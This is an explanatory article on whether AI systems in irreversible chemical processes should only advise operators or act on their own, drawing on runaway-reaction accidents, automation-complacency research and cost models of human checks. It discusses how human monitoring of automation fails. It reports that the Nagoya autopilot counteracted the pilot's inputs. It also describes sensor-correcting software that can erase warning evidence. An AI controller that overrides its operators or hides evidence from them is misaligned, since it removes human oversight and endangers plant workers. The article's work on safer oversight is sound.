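# AI that advises and AI that acts in irreversible industrial processes, and the evidence on automation complacency

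## Irreversible processes and the range from advice to autonomous control

Some industrial processes can fail irreversibly, as when a chemical reaction runs away or a storage tank implodes. AI systems now help run such processes, and they differ in how much they leave to people. An advisory system, or copilot, warns or recommends while a person decides and acts. An autonomous system, or autopilot, carries out its own decisions while a person at most supervises. Having a person decide protects the plant from a wrong recommendation only if that person notices the error in time. Psychologists and engineers have spent decades measuring how often people notice such errors.

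### A reactor and its point of no return

A batch reactor is a closed, stirred vessel that makes one lot of product at a time. In *Runaway Chemical Reaction at Corden Pharmachem, Cork*, Gakhar, Rowe and colleagues reconstructed what happened in one such vessel in Ireland in April 2008. The recipe required operators to load 566 kg of molten picoline-N-oxide, add 1,020 litres of acetone, cool the mixture to 15–25°C, and only then draw in 702 kg of a second reactant, diethylcarbamoyl chloride (DECC), over 45 to 60 minutes. Picoline-N-oxide and DECC give off heat as they react. The acetone absorbs some of that heat, keeps the mixture thin enough to stir, and limits the temperature by boiling.

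Much of the risk therefore lies in deciding whether the vessel is ready for the DECC. On the night of 28 April, the operators added the DECC although the acetone had not gone in. Nobody established why, although the procedure called for a double sign-off on the acetone step and a note of the volume in the vessel. Later laboratory tests showed that without solvent, and with only half the DECC, the reaction could heat the mixture by 92°C if no heat escaped, compared with 41°C for the normal recipe. The salt that the reaction forms began to decompose at 44°C, roughly the temperature at which the addition had started; in acetone, it began to decompose at 71.5°C. That first decomposition could heat the vessel until the picoline-N-oxide broke down as well. The laboratory stopped its test of the second stage above 26 bar for fear of bursting the test cell; the reactor's design pressure was 6 bar.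 One operator died, another was seriously injured, and some months later the management decided to close the site.

Until the DECC began to flow, an operator who noticed the mistake could easily have corrected it by stopping and adding the acetone. Early in the addition, stopping the feed would probably still have prevented the harm, since in the tests the intended reaction stopped producing heat soon after the feed ended. Decomposition does not depend on the feed, so once it makes heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it, shutting off the DECC no longer helps. The reactor has then passed its point of no return, after which no available action prevents the harm. An irreversible process is an industrial process in which some wrong actions or delays cause harm that no later action can undo.

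The point after which operators can no longer stop a reaction depends partly on the recipe. At a polymer plant run by Synthron, managers scaled up a batch and put all the additional monomer into the first charge. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, this more than doubled the rate of heat release and overwhelmed the condenser. The explosion killed one worker and injured 14. Much of the energy was in the vessel before there was a reaction to monitor. *When Workarounds Backfire* includes gradual addition among its design principles because an operator who feeds a reactant slowly can still stop.

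Harms also differ in how reversible they are. A company can remake a spoiled batch with more materials and time, but replacing a burst reactor takes far longer, and a death cannot be reversed. In a single accident, different harms can become irreversible at different times. In Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024, a vent valve on a caramel-colouring reactor failed shut. Trapped gas raised the pressure and temperature until the sugar inside decomposed too fast for the cooling water to control. The site's procedures required evacuation once the reactor exceeded its safe operating limits, which makes sense because people can still leave when it may be too late to save the vessel. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) records that the staff stayed and kept troubleshooting. Two of them died in a control room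 40 feet from the reactor. The explosion caused about $30 million in damage on the site and $10 million in the neighbourhood.

### The layers of a plant

Automatic regulation, the lowest layer of control, runs such a vessel from moment to moment. A controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target value (the set point) and moves a valve to correct any difference. The Louisville vent valve was part of such a loop, which held the pressure steady. Above regulation, many plants have optimisation software that adjusts the set points to raise yield or save energy, within limits engineers have fixed. The next layer is alarms, which alert the operator when a measurement leaves its normal range. The operator then has to work out the cause and choose a response.

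A safety instrumented system backs up the operator. It is a separate automatic layer that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the Cork reactor, such a system might shut off the DECC feed at a set temperature, whatever the operator or the ordinary controller was doing. Mechanical devices, such as a disc that bursts under pressure, are a last resort.

How well these layers work depends on how well engineers anticipate what can go wrong. In Louisville the emergency relief system opened, but the pressure still reached 237 pounds per square inch, more than three times the vessel's limit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that the relief system would have needed to be four times larger. Nobody at the site had known the sugar could react that way, and the site had no alarms on its safe operating limits. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents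 in selected CSB case histories* describes a dye reactor with even fewer safeguards. It had no temperature or pressure alarms, no automatic shutdown, and no means of dumping or quenching the batch, which left the operator as nearly the only protection. Its chart recorder could not register temperatures above 150°C, although the dye began to decompose at 195°C.

Machines took over routine control long ago. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, remains the usual starting point for the subject. It noted that a process plant might automate normal running and shutdown while people still handled start-up and abnormal conditions. The present dispute about AI therefore concerns the work of diagnosing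 an unusual state and deciding what to do about it.

The Cork explosion shows what such a diagnosis involves. The control system had recorded no acetone flow and no drop in the level of the acetone tank. It had also recorded different readings from two temperature probes, because liquid covered the lower probe but did not properly cover the upper one. These readings differ in every normal batch until the acetone goes in, so the difference was a sign of danger only to someone who knew it should have ended by then. Gakhar and colleagues drew that inference from the trend data after the explosion.

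### Levels and stages of automation

The standard scale for dividing such work between person and machine comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how operators might share control of remote vehicles and manipulator arms with a computer, and set out ten levels. Later writers usually condense the original, as the table here does. The table's last column places the forms of AI control on the scale.

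| Level | What the computer does | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Manual |
| 2 | Lists the options | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Advisory |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Act after approval |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Act unless vetoed |
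| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Autonomous |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Autonomous |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so | Autonomous |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Autonomous |

The practical difference between levels 5 and 6 is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the computer recommends starting the DECC feed, an inattentive operator at level 5 leaves the valve shut, which is safe, while at level 6 the feed begins. Level 6 is safer for an emergency quench, because an operator who misses the message at level 5 leaves a hot reactor unquenched.

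The word "copilot" fits levels 2 to 4 only loosely. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an essay on what AI designers can learn from aviation, the human pilot makes the critical decisions and assigns or withdraws the copilot's tasks, but the copilot can also take over tasks as needed, which is more than advice. A product's name therefore doesn't reliably show whether the product can operate a valve.

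A single number for the level of automation also omits which parts of the work are automated. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The degree of automation is the combined level across these stages. At Cork, the instruments collected the readings automatically, but the operators had to interpret them, judge whether to proceed, and feed the DECC from drums. An advisory system would add automatic analysis and a recommended decision, and an autonomous one would also operate the feed valve. The low-level pressure loop and the safety instrumented system are automatic through all four stages, though each handles one narrow task. *Level of automation effects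 on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes researchers' hope that, at intermediate levels, an operator who keeps part of the work might stay involved enough to step in when the automation fails.

### Errors that reach the vessel

An operator's ability to step in depends on situation awareness, which means knowing the present state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. At the Cork reactor, an operator with good situation awareness would have seen that the probes still disagreed, understood that the solvent was missing, and foreseen what the DECC would do. Readings are harder to interpret than to see. For example, a reactor that is too cold can be dangerous, though it may look safer than a hot one. AIChE's *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a safety bulletin for plant staff, treats the lower temperature limit as critical too, because unreacted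 material builds up in the cold and can release its heat later.

An advisory system adds two kinds of operator error. Suppose software checks each batch before the DECC step. If it fails to flag the missing acetone and the operator proceeds because no warning came, the operator has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automation did not report it. A commission error is a wrong action taken on the automation's recommendation, such as starting the feed when the software wrongly recommends it, despite contrary evidence from the probes. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* describes both errors in the early years of the aircraft autopilot, when some pilots accepted its output blindly and others failed to act unless it alerted them.

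For commission errors the useful measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the person detects and stops. The rate of wrong actions that reach the plant is then

wrong actions per recommendation = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose one recommendation in 200 is wrong and operators catch three out of four wrong ones. One recommendation in 800 then leads to a wrong action. If their checking slackens and they catch only half, the rate doubles to one in 400, even though the software is no less accurate. If nobody checks, it is one in 200. Omission errors add to these figures, because when the system gives no recommendation, the operator has nothing to stop.

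### Bainbridge's argument

In the formula, the catch rate is a property of the operator, but Bainbridge gave reasons to think that the automation itself lowers it. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can specify. The operator gets the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes handling rare faults nobody foresaw, and must also monitor whether the automation works.

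The tasks left to the operator are hard, and the job no longer trains anyone for them. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic plant for years may perform like a novice when they have to take over, just when a fault calls for unusual actions. They also lack knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

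Monitoring the computer is at least as hard as taking over from it, and boredom is only part of the reason. The company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. Batch processes are even harder to monitor because the correct values change from step to step, as the probe readings at Cork did. A controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is out of control.

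*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on earlier studies of process operators and pilots. Some of its evidence is anecdotal, such as the plant where operators switched to manual on the night shift unless management was present. It gives strong reasons to expect poor checking but doesn't estimate how poor. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures, arguing that these remedies also work only because people adapt them to circumstances. The Cork batch procedure similarly depended on people. It guarded against a short charge of acetone with an instruction to record the volume, which protects a reactor only if somebody thinks about the number.

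Bainbridge applied her argument to computer advice as well. She expected operators who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and to get no practice in thinking about the process. In one study she cited, performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She saw no reason to use a person merely to carry out the computer's instructions, since the computer could control a more reliable device instead.

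## When a system should advise and when it should act

Operators who carry out a computer's instructions improve the result only when they refuse wrong ones. They also refuse some correct instructions, and they delay the batch while they decide. A plant choosing between software that recommends and software that acts can estimate how much money the correct refusals save and compare it with what the mistaken refusals and delays cost.

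### The expected cost of a human check

Take a single recommendation, such as to start the DECC feed at Cork. The comparison needs six quantities:

- *e*, the software's error rate
- *c*, the operator's catch rate
- *L*, the loss if a wrong action reaches the plant
- *v*, the share of good recommendations that the operator wrongly rejects
- *B*, the cost of one such rejection
- *D*, the cost of the delay while the operator checks

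If nobody checks, wrong actions cost e·L per recommendation on average. An operator who catches a share c of them saves e·c·L. Good recommendations make up 1 − e of the total, and the operator spoils a share v of those at a cost of B each. The delay costs D every time. A human check therefore pays when

e·c·L > (1 − e)·v·B + D.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one recommendation in 200 is wrong (e = 0.005) and acting on a wrong one costs $2 million. An operator checks every recommendation, and each check causes a delay that costs $500. The operator also rejects 2% of good recommendations, at $50,000 each. If the operator catches 60% of the wrong recommendations, checking saves $6,000 per recommendation and costs about $1,495, of which $995 comes from rejecting good ones. Checking costs more than it saves if the operator catches fewer than about 15% of the wrong recommendations.

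That required catch rate is low, and it falls further as the potential loss grows. If a wrong action costs $20 million, a catch rate of 1.5% is enough. For harm on the scale of the Cork explosion, almost any check is worth having, as long as the delay costs little. Even without the catch rates measured in experiments, the inequality shows that a mediocre checker can be worth paying for.

An operator who catches more errors can still add less value, because a suspicious operator also rejects more good advice. In the example, an operator who catches 60% of errors and rejects 2% of good recommendations is worth about $4,500 per recommendation after costs, while one who catches 80% but rejects 10% is worth about $2,500.

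Better software also weakens the case for the check. At a catch rate of 60%, letting the software act becomes cheaper on average once fewer than about one recommendation in 800 is wrong. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, a plant would need about 2,400 recommendations in a row without an error, which takes more than three years at two batches a day. With $20 million at stake, the break-even error rate is one in 8,000 and the trial would last over 30 years. So for the worst accidents, a plant can't establish from its own operating record that the software is reliable enough to act alone. It would need other evidence, such as tests on simulated faults, and the value of those tests depends on which faults are chosen.

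### Acting, asking and doing nothing

The inequality uses one average error rate, but software can often attach a probability to each case. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out how a program should use such a probability. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

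Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, then

expected utility of acting = p × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (utility of an unwanted action),

and a matching equation covers doing nothing. Plotted against p, the two are straight lines that cross at a threshold p*, above which the program should act. Solving for the crossing gives

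p* = cost of a wrong action ÷ (cost of a wrong action + gain from a right action),

with both measured against doing nothing. Asking adds another line to the graph. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, while a question before a wanted action gains less than simply acting. The program then has two thresholds: it does nothing at low probabilities, asks in the middle, and acts at high ones.

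The reactor figures fit this scheme if p is the probability that the vessel is ready for the DECC. Holding a ready batch costs $50,000, and feeding an unready one costs $2 million. If the operator catches 60% of errors, the software should hold the batch when p is below about 94%, ask the operator when p is between 94% and 99.875%, and start the feed itself above that. The upper threshold corresponds to the error rate of one in 800 found earlier. If the operator catches only 15% of errors, the range for asking narrows to between about 97% and 99.5%. At a catch rate of about 3%, that range disappears, and the software should either hold the batch or feed it without asking.

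LookOut asked email users what they wanted, which they already knew, but a plant operator who is asked whether the acetone is in the vessel has to find out and may get it wrong. Horvitz's framework can account for this only if the designer includes the operator's errors when estimating the value of asking. If the designer assumes the answer will always be correct, the system will ask too often.

Horvitz also showed how circumstances move the thresholds. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm and the threshold falls. In a plant, the threshold depends most on the action. An emergency quench floods the vessel to stop the reaction. Suppose it always ruins a $50,000 batch but prevents a $2 million loss if the runaway is real. The software should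 quench if the probability of a runaway is above 2.5%. With no operator to ask, it should start the DECC feed only if it is more than 97.6% sure that it should.

Engineers can set such thresholds directly, as LookOut's users could, without estimating how bad each outcome would be. Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen this way still implies a judgement about how bad the outcomes are relative to each other. An engineer who programs the quench to fire at a probability of 50% is treating a burst reactor as only twice as bad as a spoiled batch.

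### Detecting failures

A person or a machine has to notice the fault before anyone can decide on a quench. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between them. The criterion depends on the probabilities of misses and false alarms for each, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

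How often batches fail can determine whether a system should act or only advise. Suppose an operator misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of normal batches, while an automatic detector misses 2% of failures but raises false alarms in 2% of normal batches. A miss costs $2 million and a false alarm $50,000. If one batch in 100 fails, the operator's errors cost about $4,250 a batch and the detector's about $1,390. If one batch in 1,000 fails and the error rates stay the same, the operator's errors cost about $650 a batch and the detector's about $1,040, mostly from false alarms.

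That conclusion assumes that people watch equally well however rare the failure is. An operator who has seen no fault for three years may miss far more than 20%. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion still works, but the miss rate has to come from operators who face failures as rare as the plant's. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss decision criteria other than expected value. A company might want one of these if a single large loss would close it, as one closed the Cork site.

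### What a pause is worth

Economists have a general account of why it can pay to hold back from an irreversible step. It goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it for a piece of land that someone may develop now or later. Development is permanent, and its future benefits, like those of preservation, are uncertain. Someone who waits learns what those benefits are and then picks the better use. Someone who ignores the chance to learn has to commit to whichever use looks better on average. The difference is the option value:

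option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the expected value. An average of best choices is never lower than the best average choice, so the option value is never negative. Fisher stresses that this doesn't depend on disliking risk.

The reactor example also fits this formula. When the software is 99.5% sure that the vessel is ready, the better immediate choice is to start the feed, at an expected loss of $10,000. If a pause revealed the vessel's true state, the operator would feed a ready batch and correct an unready one. This would eliminate the expected loss, so the option value of the pause is $10,000. An operator with a 60% catch rate obtains $6,000 of that value, which is the left side of the inequality.

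A pause is useful only if it brings new information while the choice stays open. An operator who spends the ten minutes looking at the same readings that misled the software may learn nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if ignorance can't be resolved. Walking to the vessel and checking the acetone tank's level would add information, so a plant can make a pause more useful by specifying what the operator must look at.

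A pause can do more harm than good even when it gives time to learn something useful. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of keeping the choice open, both of which economists have called option value. The distinction hardly matters for the DECC feed, where waiting costs $500, but it matters a great deal when the danger grows during the wait. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where acting too early wastes unrecoverable money and acting too late allows irreversible warming. An operator who suspects a runaway faces the same problem, with minutes to decide.

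### When waiting is the irreversible error

In a runaway, heat speeds up the reaction, and the faster reaction gives off more heat. The time to maximum rate (TMR) is how long a mixture takes, from a given starting temperature and with no heat escaping, to reach its greatest rate of heat release. Mettler Toledo, an instrument maker, uses TMR to indicate how probable a thermal accident is. As Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability* explains, no direct measure of that probability exists, so engineers judge instead whether a runaway would leave enough time to regain control.

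The usual estimate is

TMR = c_p·R·T² / (q·E).

Here c_p is the mixture's heat capacity, R the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, q the heat output per kilogram at that temperature, and E the activation energy, which determines how steeply the reaction speeds up as it warms. The mixture starts warming at a rate of q/c_p, and each rise of R·T²/E degrees multiplies the heat output by about 2.7. Each degree therefore takes less time than the one before. These times add up to the formula's result, which is the time the first rise of R·T²/E degrees would take at the starting rate.

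An invented mixture with c_p = 2,000 J/kg·K and E = 100 kJ/mol gives off 10 W/kg at 100 °C. It first warms by only 0.3 °C a minute, and its heat output grows 2.7-fold with every 11.6 °C rise. Dividing 11.6 by 0.3 gives about 39 minutes. The table shows the same mixture at other starting temperatures.

| Starting temperature | Heat output | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 0.2 W/kg | about 25 hours |
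| 80 °C | 1.6 W/kg | about 3.6 hours |
| 100 °C | 10 W/kg | about 39 minutes |
| 120 °C | 52 W/kg | about 8 minutes |
| 140 °C | 227 W/kg | about 2 minutes |

At 60 °C, the shift has time to call in a chemist and discuss the problem. That is close to this mixture's TD24, a standard reference point that NETZSCH, another instrument maker, describes as the starting temperature that leaves 24 hours before a runaway. At 120 °C, an operator who needs ten minutes to diagnose the fault is too late.

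The early part of a runaway also looks harmless. Starting from 100 °C, the mixture warms by only about 8 °C in the first half of its 39 minutes. When it has warmed by 16 °C, about ten minutes remain, so an operator who waits for an unmistakable rise loses most of the time available to act.

This changes D in the cost comparison from a small fixed sum to a fraction of the loss from a runaway. Suppose the software estimates a 30% probability of a runaway, and the operator would finish checking too late to stop it. Waiting then costs an average of 30% of $2 million, or $600,000. It can save at most the batch in the other 70% of cases, for an average saving of $35,000.

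TMR is a rough guide to how fast a response must be. The operator has less time than it suggests, because cooling or quenching has to take effect before the reaction produces heat too fast for it to control. A lecture from Masaryk University's *Thermal Safety* (2020) therefore lists a separate time of no return. The formula also leaves out the heat that a real vessel loses and the reactant that the reaction uses up. The American standards body ASTM covers the calculation in its *Standard Practice for Calculation of Hazard Potential Figures of Merit* (2015), and ASTM (2019) warns that such figures rest on numerous assumptions and should not be used to predict actual performance. Engineers can use TMR to compare mixtures and to decide which responses are too urgent to leave to a person, but it would be a poor way to tell operators how much time they have left.

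Automatic control can respond well within these times. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) simulated a reactor whose controller cuts the feed when the cooling nears its limit. With its final settings, the controller met its two response targets in 28 and 35 seconds. More aggressive settings met them in 15 and 21 seconds, but in one simulated batch they interacted badly with the other control loops. The temperature oscillated until it reached the 100 °C trip limit after about an hour and a half. Because faster automatic action can create the hazard it is meant to prevent, engineers have to test it over whole batches.

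### Rejected take-offs

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed mathematically who should act when an aircraft's engine fails as it accelerates along the runway. The standard rule is to stop if the speed is still below V1, the take-off decision speed, and otherwise to continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. Inagaki (2003) explains in *Adaptive Automation* that pilots find this simple rule hard to follow because they have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide, and start slowing the aircraft.

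Inagaki's model compares the expected losses from letting the pilot or the computer decide what to do after an engine-failure alert. It assumes that the alert may be false and that the pilot may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or may hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is genuine. The losses from wrong and late decisions depend on the circumstances. On these assumptions, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide while the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation.

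The result depends on the effect of hesitating. A pilot well below V1 can take another second to decide and still stop, but close to V1 that second carries the aircraft past the speed at which it can safely stop, so hesitating amounts to deciding to take off. The proof holds only under the model's assumptions, but these are mild, and a runaway reactor meets similar ones as its temperature rises.

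In Inagaki's original analysis, conventional warnings were not effective at reducing overrun accidents. An "engine failure" message means stop if it appears before V1 and go if it appears after, and pilots sometimes get this wrong. He proposed a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments with Takae and Moray, however, the improved display alone didn't make decisions as accurate as transferring authority between pilot and computer did.

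Inagaki also reports a study closer to process plants, in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power station, including the step of shutting off the coolant flow in a pipe. They compared automation that needs approval (level 5), automation that proceeds unless vetoed (level 6), and automation that acts and then informs the operator (level 7). Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator, so the best level depended on whether time or the operator's mental capacity was more limited. All of the operators were computer simulations.

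If operators have to switch the automation on themselves, they may be too busy or tired to do so when they need it. Inagaki cites William Rouse's argument that people who have the capacity to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. In laboratory studies by Harris and colleagues, when workload changed abruptly, automation that started by itself could help more than automation that participants had to start. Tired participants were also less likely to switch the automation on.

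Giving a machine authority to act creates a different danger, as the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya illustrates. The pilot accidentally commanded the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land without properly cancelling the command. The autopilot counteracted his inputs as it would a disturbance, with increasing force, and he pushed harder in response. Operators need to be able to see what a system that can act is set to do, and to take back control.

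### A rule and its limits

These results suggest that software should move the plant to a known safe state on its own, but only advise on moves that commit the plant. Stopping the DECC feed loses at most a batch, and starting it late costs a few hundred dollars, but stopping it late or starting it wrongly can destroy the reactor. The software and the operator should therefore each be able to stop the feed alone, but starting it should require both. Safety instrumented systems already move plants to a safe state automatically at fixed limits. Predictive software could act sooner, and sometimes more gently. Horvitz advised that an uncertain program should do less, but do it correctly. A reactor controller could likewise slow the feed when the probability of trouble is modest, and quench the reaction only when it is higher.

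The rule fails where no safe state exists. An aircraft near V1 has none, since stopping and continuing are both dangerous, and the computer has to choose between them. Some actions are also safe only for a limited time, as stopping the feed was at Cork, so any list of safe actions needs to include how long each one stays safe.

Shutdown can also be hazardous. Hard cooling, for example, can set up the delayed runaway described in the AIChE bulletin. Every false shutdown also leads to another start-up, which brings more chances for error. Suppose one restart in 100 led to a $2 million accident. Each quench would then cost a further $20,000 on average, and the probability needed to justify it would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. There is still a case for automatic action, but an engineer who counts only the lost batch will set the quench to fire too readily.

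The software may also apply the wrong test for danger. *Thermal instability and runaway criteria* (2012) criticises methods that identify only the point at which a steady balance between heating and cooling breaks down. In continuous-flow reactors, the temperature can run away through oscillations that such a calculation doesn't predict. An automatic shutdown based on that calculation would act quickly on the faults its designers expected but might miss these oscillations.

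Correlated errors are the hardest limit to measure. *Systems with Human Monitors* models an operator and an alarm that both watch noisy, partly overlapping signals. Designers usually choose the threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In this analysis, that threshold is not the best for the alarm and operator together, because their joint performance depends strongly on how the operator responds to the alarm.

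Overlap also affects the catch rate, the share of the software's errors that the operator catches. Suppose the operator can see 60% of the errors independently and catches 90% of those. The other 40% come from a faulty level sensor that the operator also trusts, and the operator catches only 15% of those. The overall catch rate is 60%, as in the first example. Now suppose the vendor removes all the errors that the operator can see independently. The software's error rate falls by 60%, from one in 200 to one in 500, but the catch rate falls to 15%. Wrong actions that reach the plant drop only from 20 to 17 in every 10,000 recommendations. The check now saves $600 per recommendation and still costs about $1,500. Giving the operator a second level sensor, of a different type from the software's, could make the check worth its cost again.

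## How advisory and autonomous systems are built and used in plants

Advisory and autonomous systems handle sensor readings in much the same way until an action is chosen. Both estimate the state of the process and predict where it is heading. A second sensor helps the operator catch errors only if the operator sees its reading, not just the software's conclusion.

### From the sensors to the operator's screen

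Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, uses an advisory system called COMPAS at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Among other things, it helps operators separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar molecules, which takes a great deal of energy. According to Evonik, its engineers first simulated the process using physical models and experimental data, and checked the simulation against the real plant. They then ran more than a million operating scenarios through it and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. Engineers call this combination of physics and machine learning a grey-box model. COMPAS feeds current process data into the model and searches for the settings that meet the product specification with the least energy. It shows these settings on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to use them.

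Many of the quantities that matter have no sensor, so such software first has to estimate them. While DECC flows into the Cork reactor, the most important one is the amount that has gone in but not yet reacted, because its heat is still to come. Software could calculate how much has reacted from the heat the cooling jacket has removed, then subtract that from the amount added. Suppose that after 20 minutes 234 of the 702 kg has gone in, and the heat removed corresponds to 150 kg having reacted. That leaves 84 kg unreacted. If the jacket's flow meter reads 10% high, the software will calculate that 165 kg has reacted and only 69 kg remains, underestimating the heat to come by 18%.

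Many estimators also run a model alongside the process and correct it with each reading:

new estimate = model's value + K × (sensor's value − model's value).

The engineer sets K between 0 and 1 according to how reliable the sensor is. If K is too low, the estimate barely responds to a real change that the model didn't predict. If K is too high, a faulty sensor pulls the estimate away from the true value.

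The software then predicts what the process will do. If cooling failed, the full charge of DECC would heat a normal batch by 41°C, so 84 kg would heat it by about 5°C. Without acetone, the laboratory results imply a rise of about 22°C from the same 84 kg. If the software's model included the acetone, it would predict the smaller rise even with every sensor working, and an operator who looked only at the dashboard would have no reason to doubt the prediction.

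An optimiser then searches for the cheapest settings whose predicted results stay within the limits. These settings usually lie at a limit, because making the product purer than required uses more steam. Suppose the product must be 99.0% pure and the model's predictions have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Half the product will miss the specification if the optimiser aims for exactly 99.0%, compared with about 2% if it aims for 99.2%. When the limit is a reactor temperature, the engineer who sets the margin between the target and the limit is making a safety decision.

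Advice also takes time to reach a person. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), a paper on power grids, railways and air traffic, describes the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a reactor will pass its point of no return in 12 minutes and a quench takes four minutes to work, the operator has eight minutes to decide. If the software takes a minute to calculate and the operator looks at the screen three minutes later, four minutes remain. The display should show when the advice expires, though that time is only as accurate as the estimate of when the runaway will become irreversible.

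### From the software to the valve

When AI controls equipment without a person approving each action, engineers have to build the checks into the system. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google and its AI company DeepMind did this for cooling Google's data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use. The software discards low-confidence actions, checks the best remaining ones against safety limits set by the operators, and sends them to the data centre. The local control system checks them again, against its own limits, before carrying them out.

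A snapshot every five minutes may be enough for a cooling system, but it would be too slow for a runaway reaction. At 120°C, the hypothetical mixture in the previous section was about eight minutes from its maximum reaction rate.

Engineers can also limit how far and how fast an AI controller moves a valve. Suppose it may open a feed valve to between 20% and 60%, and move it by at most two percentage points a minute. A faulty command to go from 30% to 60% then takes 15 minutes to complete, which leaves time for alarms to sound and people to respond. But an emergency reduction from 50% to 20% also takes 15 minutes, and the controller can never shut the valve completely, so the plant needs a separate, faster way to close it. Limits on single valves can also miss dangerous combinations, such as a high feed flow and a low coolant flow that are each within range.

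A watchdog is a timer that the AI software must keep resetting. If the software crashes or the connection fails, the timer runs out and a simpler fallback controller takes over. The watchdog detects only that the resets have stopped, so software that is calculating from an hour-old reading can keep resetting the timer while it sends bad commands.

When a fallback controller takes over from the AI, it should start from the valve's current position so that the changeover doesn't disturb the process. At Google, operators can turn off AI control of the cooling at any time, and the system returns to on-site rules. A fallback works less well if the AI has moved the process into a state that the fallback's designers never considered.

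The safety instrumented system gives more protection the more independent it is of the AI and its sensors. Suppose bad commands would drive a reactor to its trip limit once in ten years, and the safety system fails one time in 100 when it is needed. An accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of the bad commands come from a faulty sensor that the safety system also uses. The safety system can't respond to those, so an accident would happen about once in 170 years.

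Software that corrects sensor readings makes this independence more important. Honeywell, a large American supplier of control systems, has developed a platform called Experion Cognition that can automatically replace the value from a drifting sensor with a calculated one, according to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026). This stops a controller from acting on a bad reading, but it can also remove evidence. At Cork, such software might have treated the disagreement between the temperature probes as a sensor fault and replaced the reading that could have warned the operators. A safety system needs its own sensors, whose readings the AI cannot replace.

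### Language models and numerical optimisers

An optimiser produces numbers, such as a temperature or a valve position, while a language-model assistant produces text, usually in answer to a question. One example is the Ovation Virtual Advisor from Emerson, another control-system supplier. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) says the assistant draws on manuals, system history and troubleshooting articles, and shows the evidence for its answers. It doesn't change the control logic. It also looks for faults without being asked, but Emerson's examples are faults in the control computers, such as a full hard disk, and not in the process itself.

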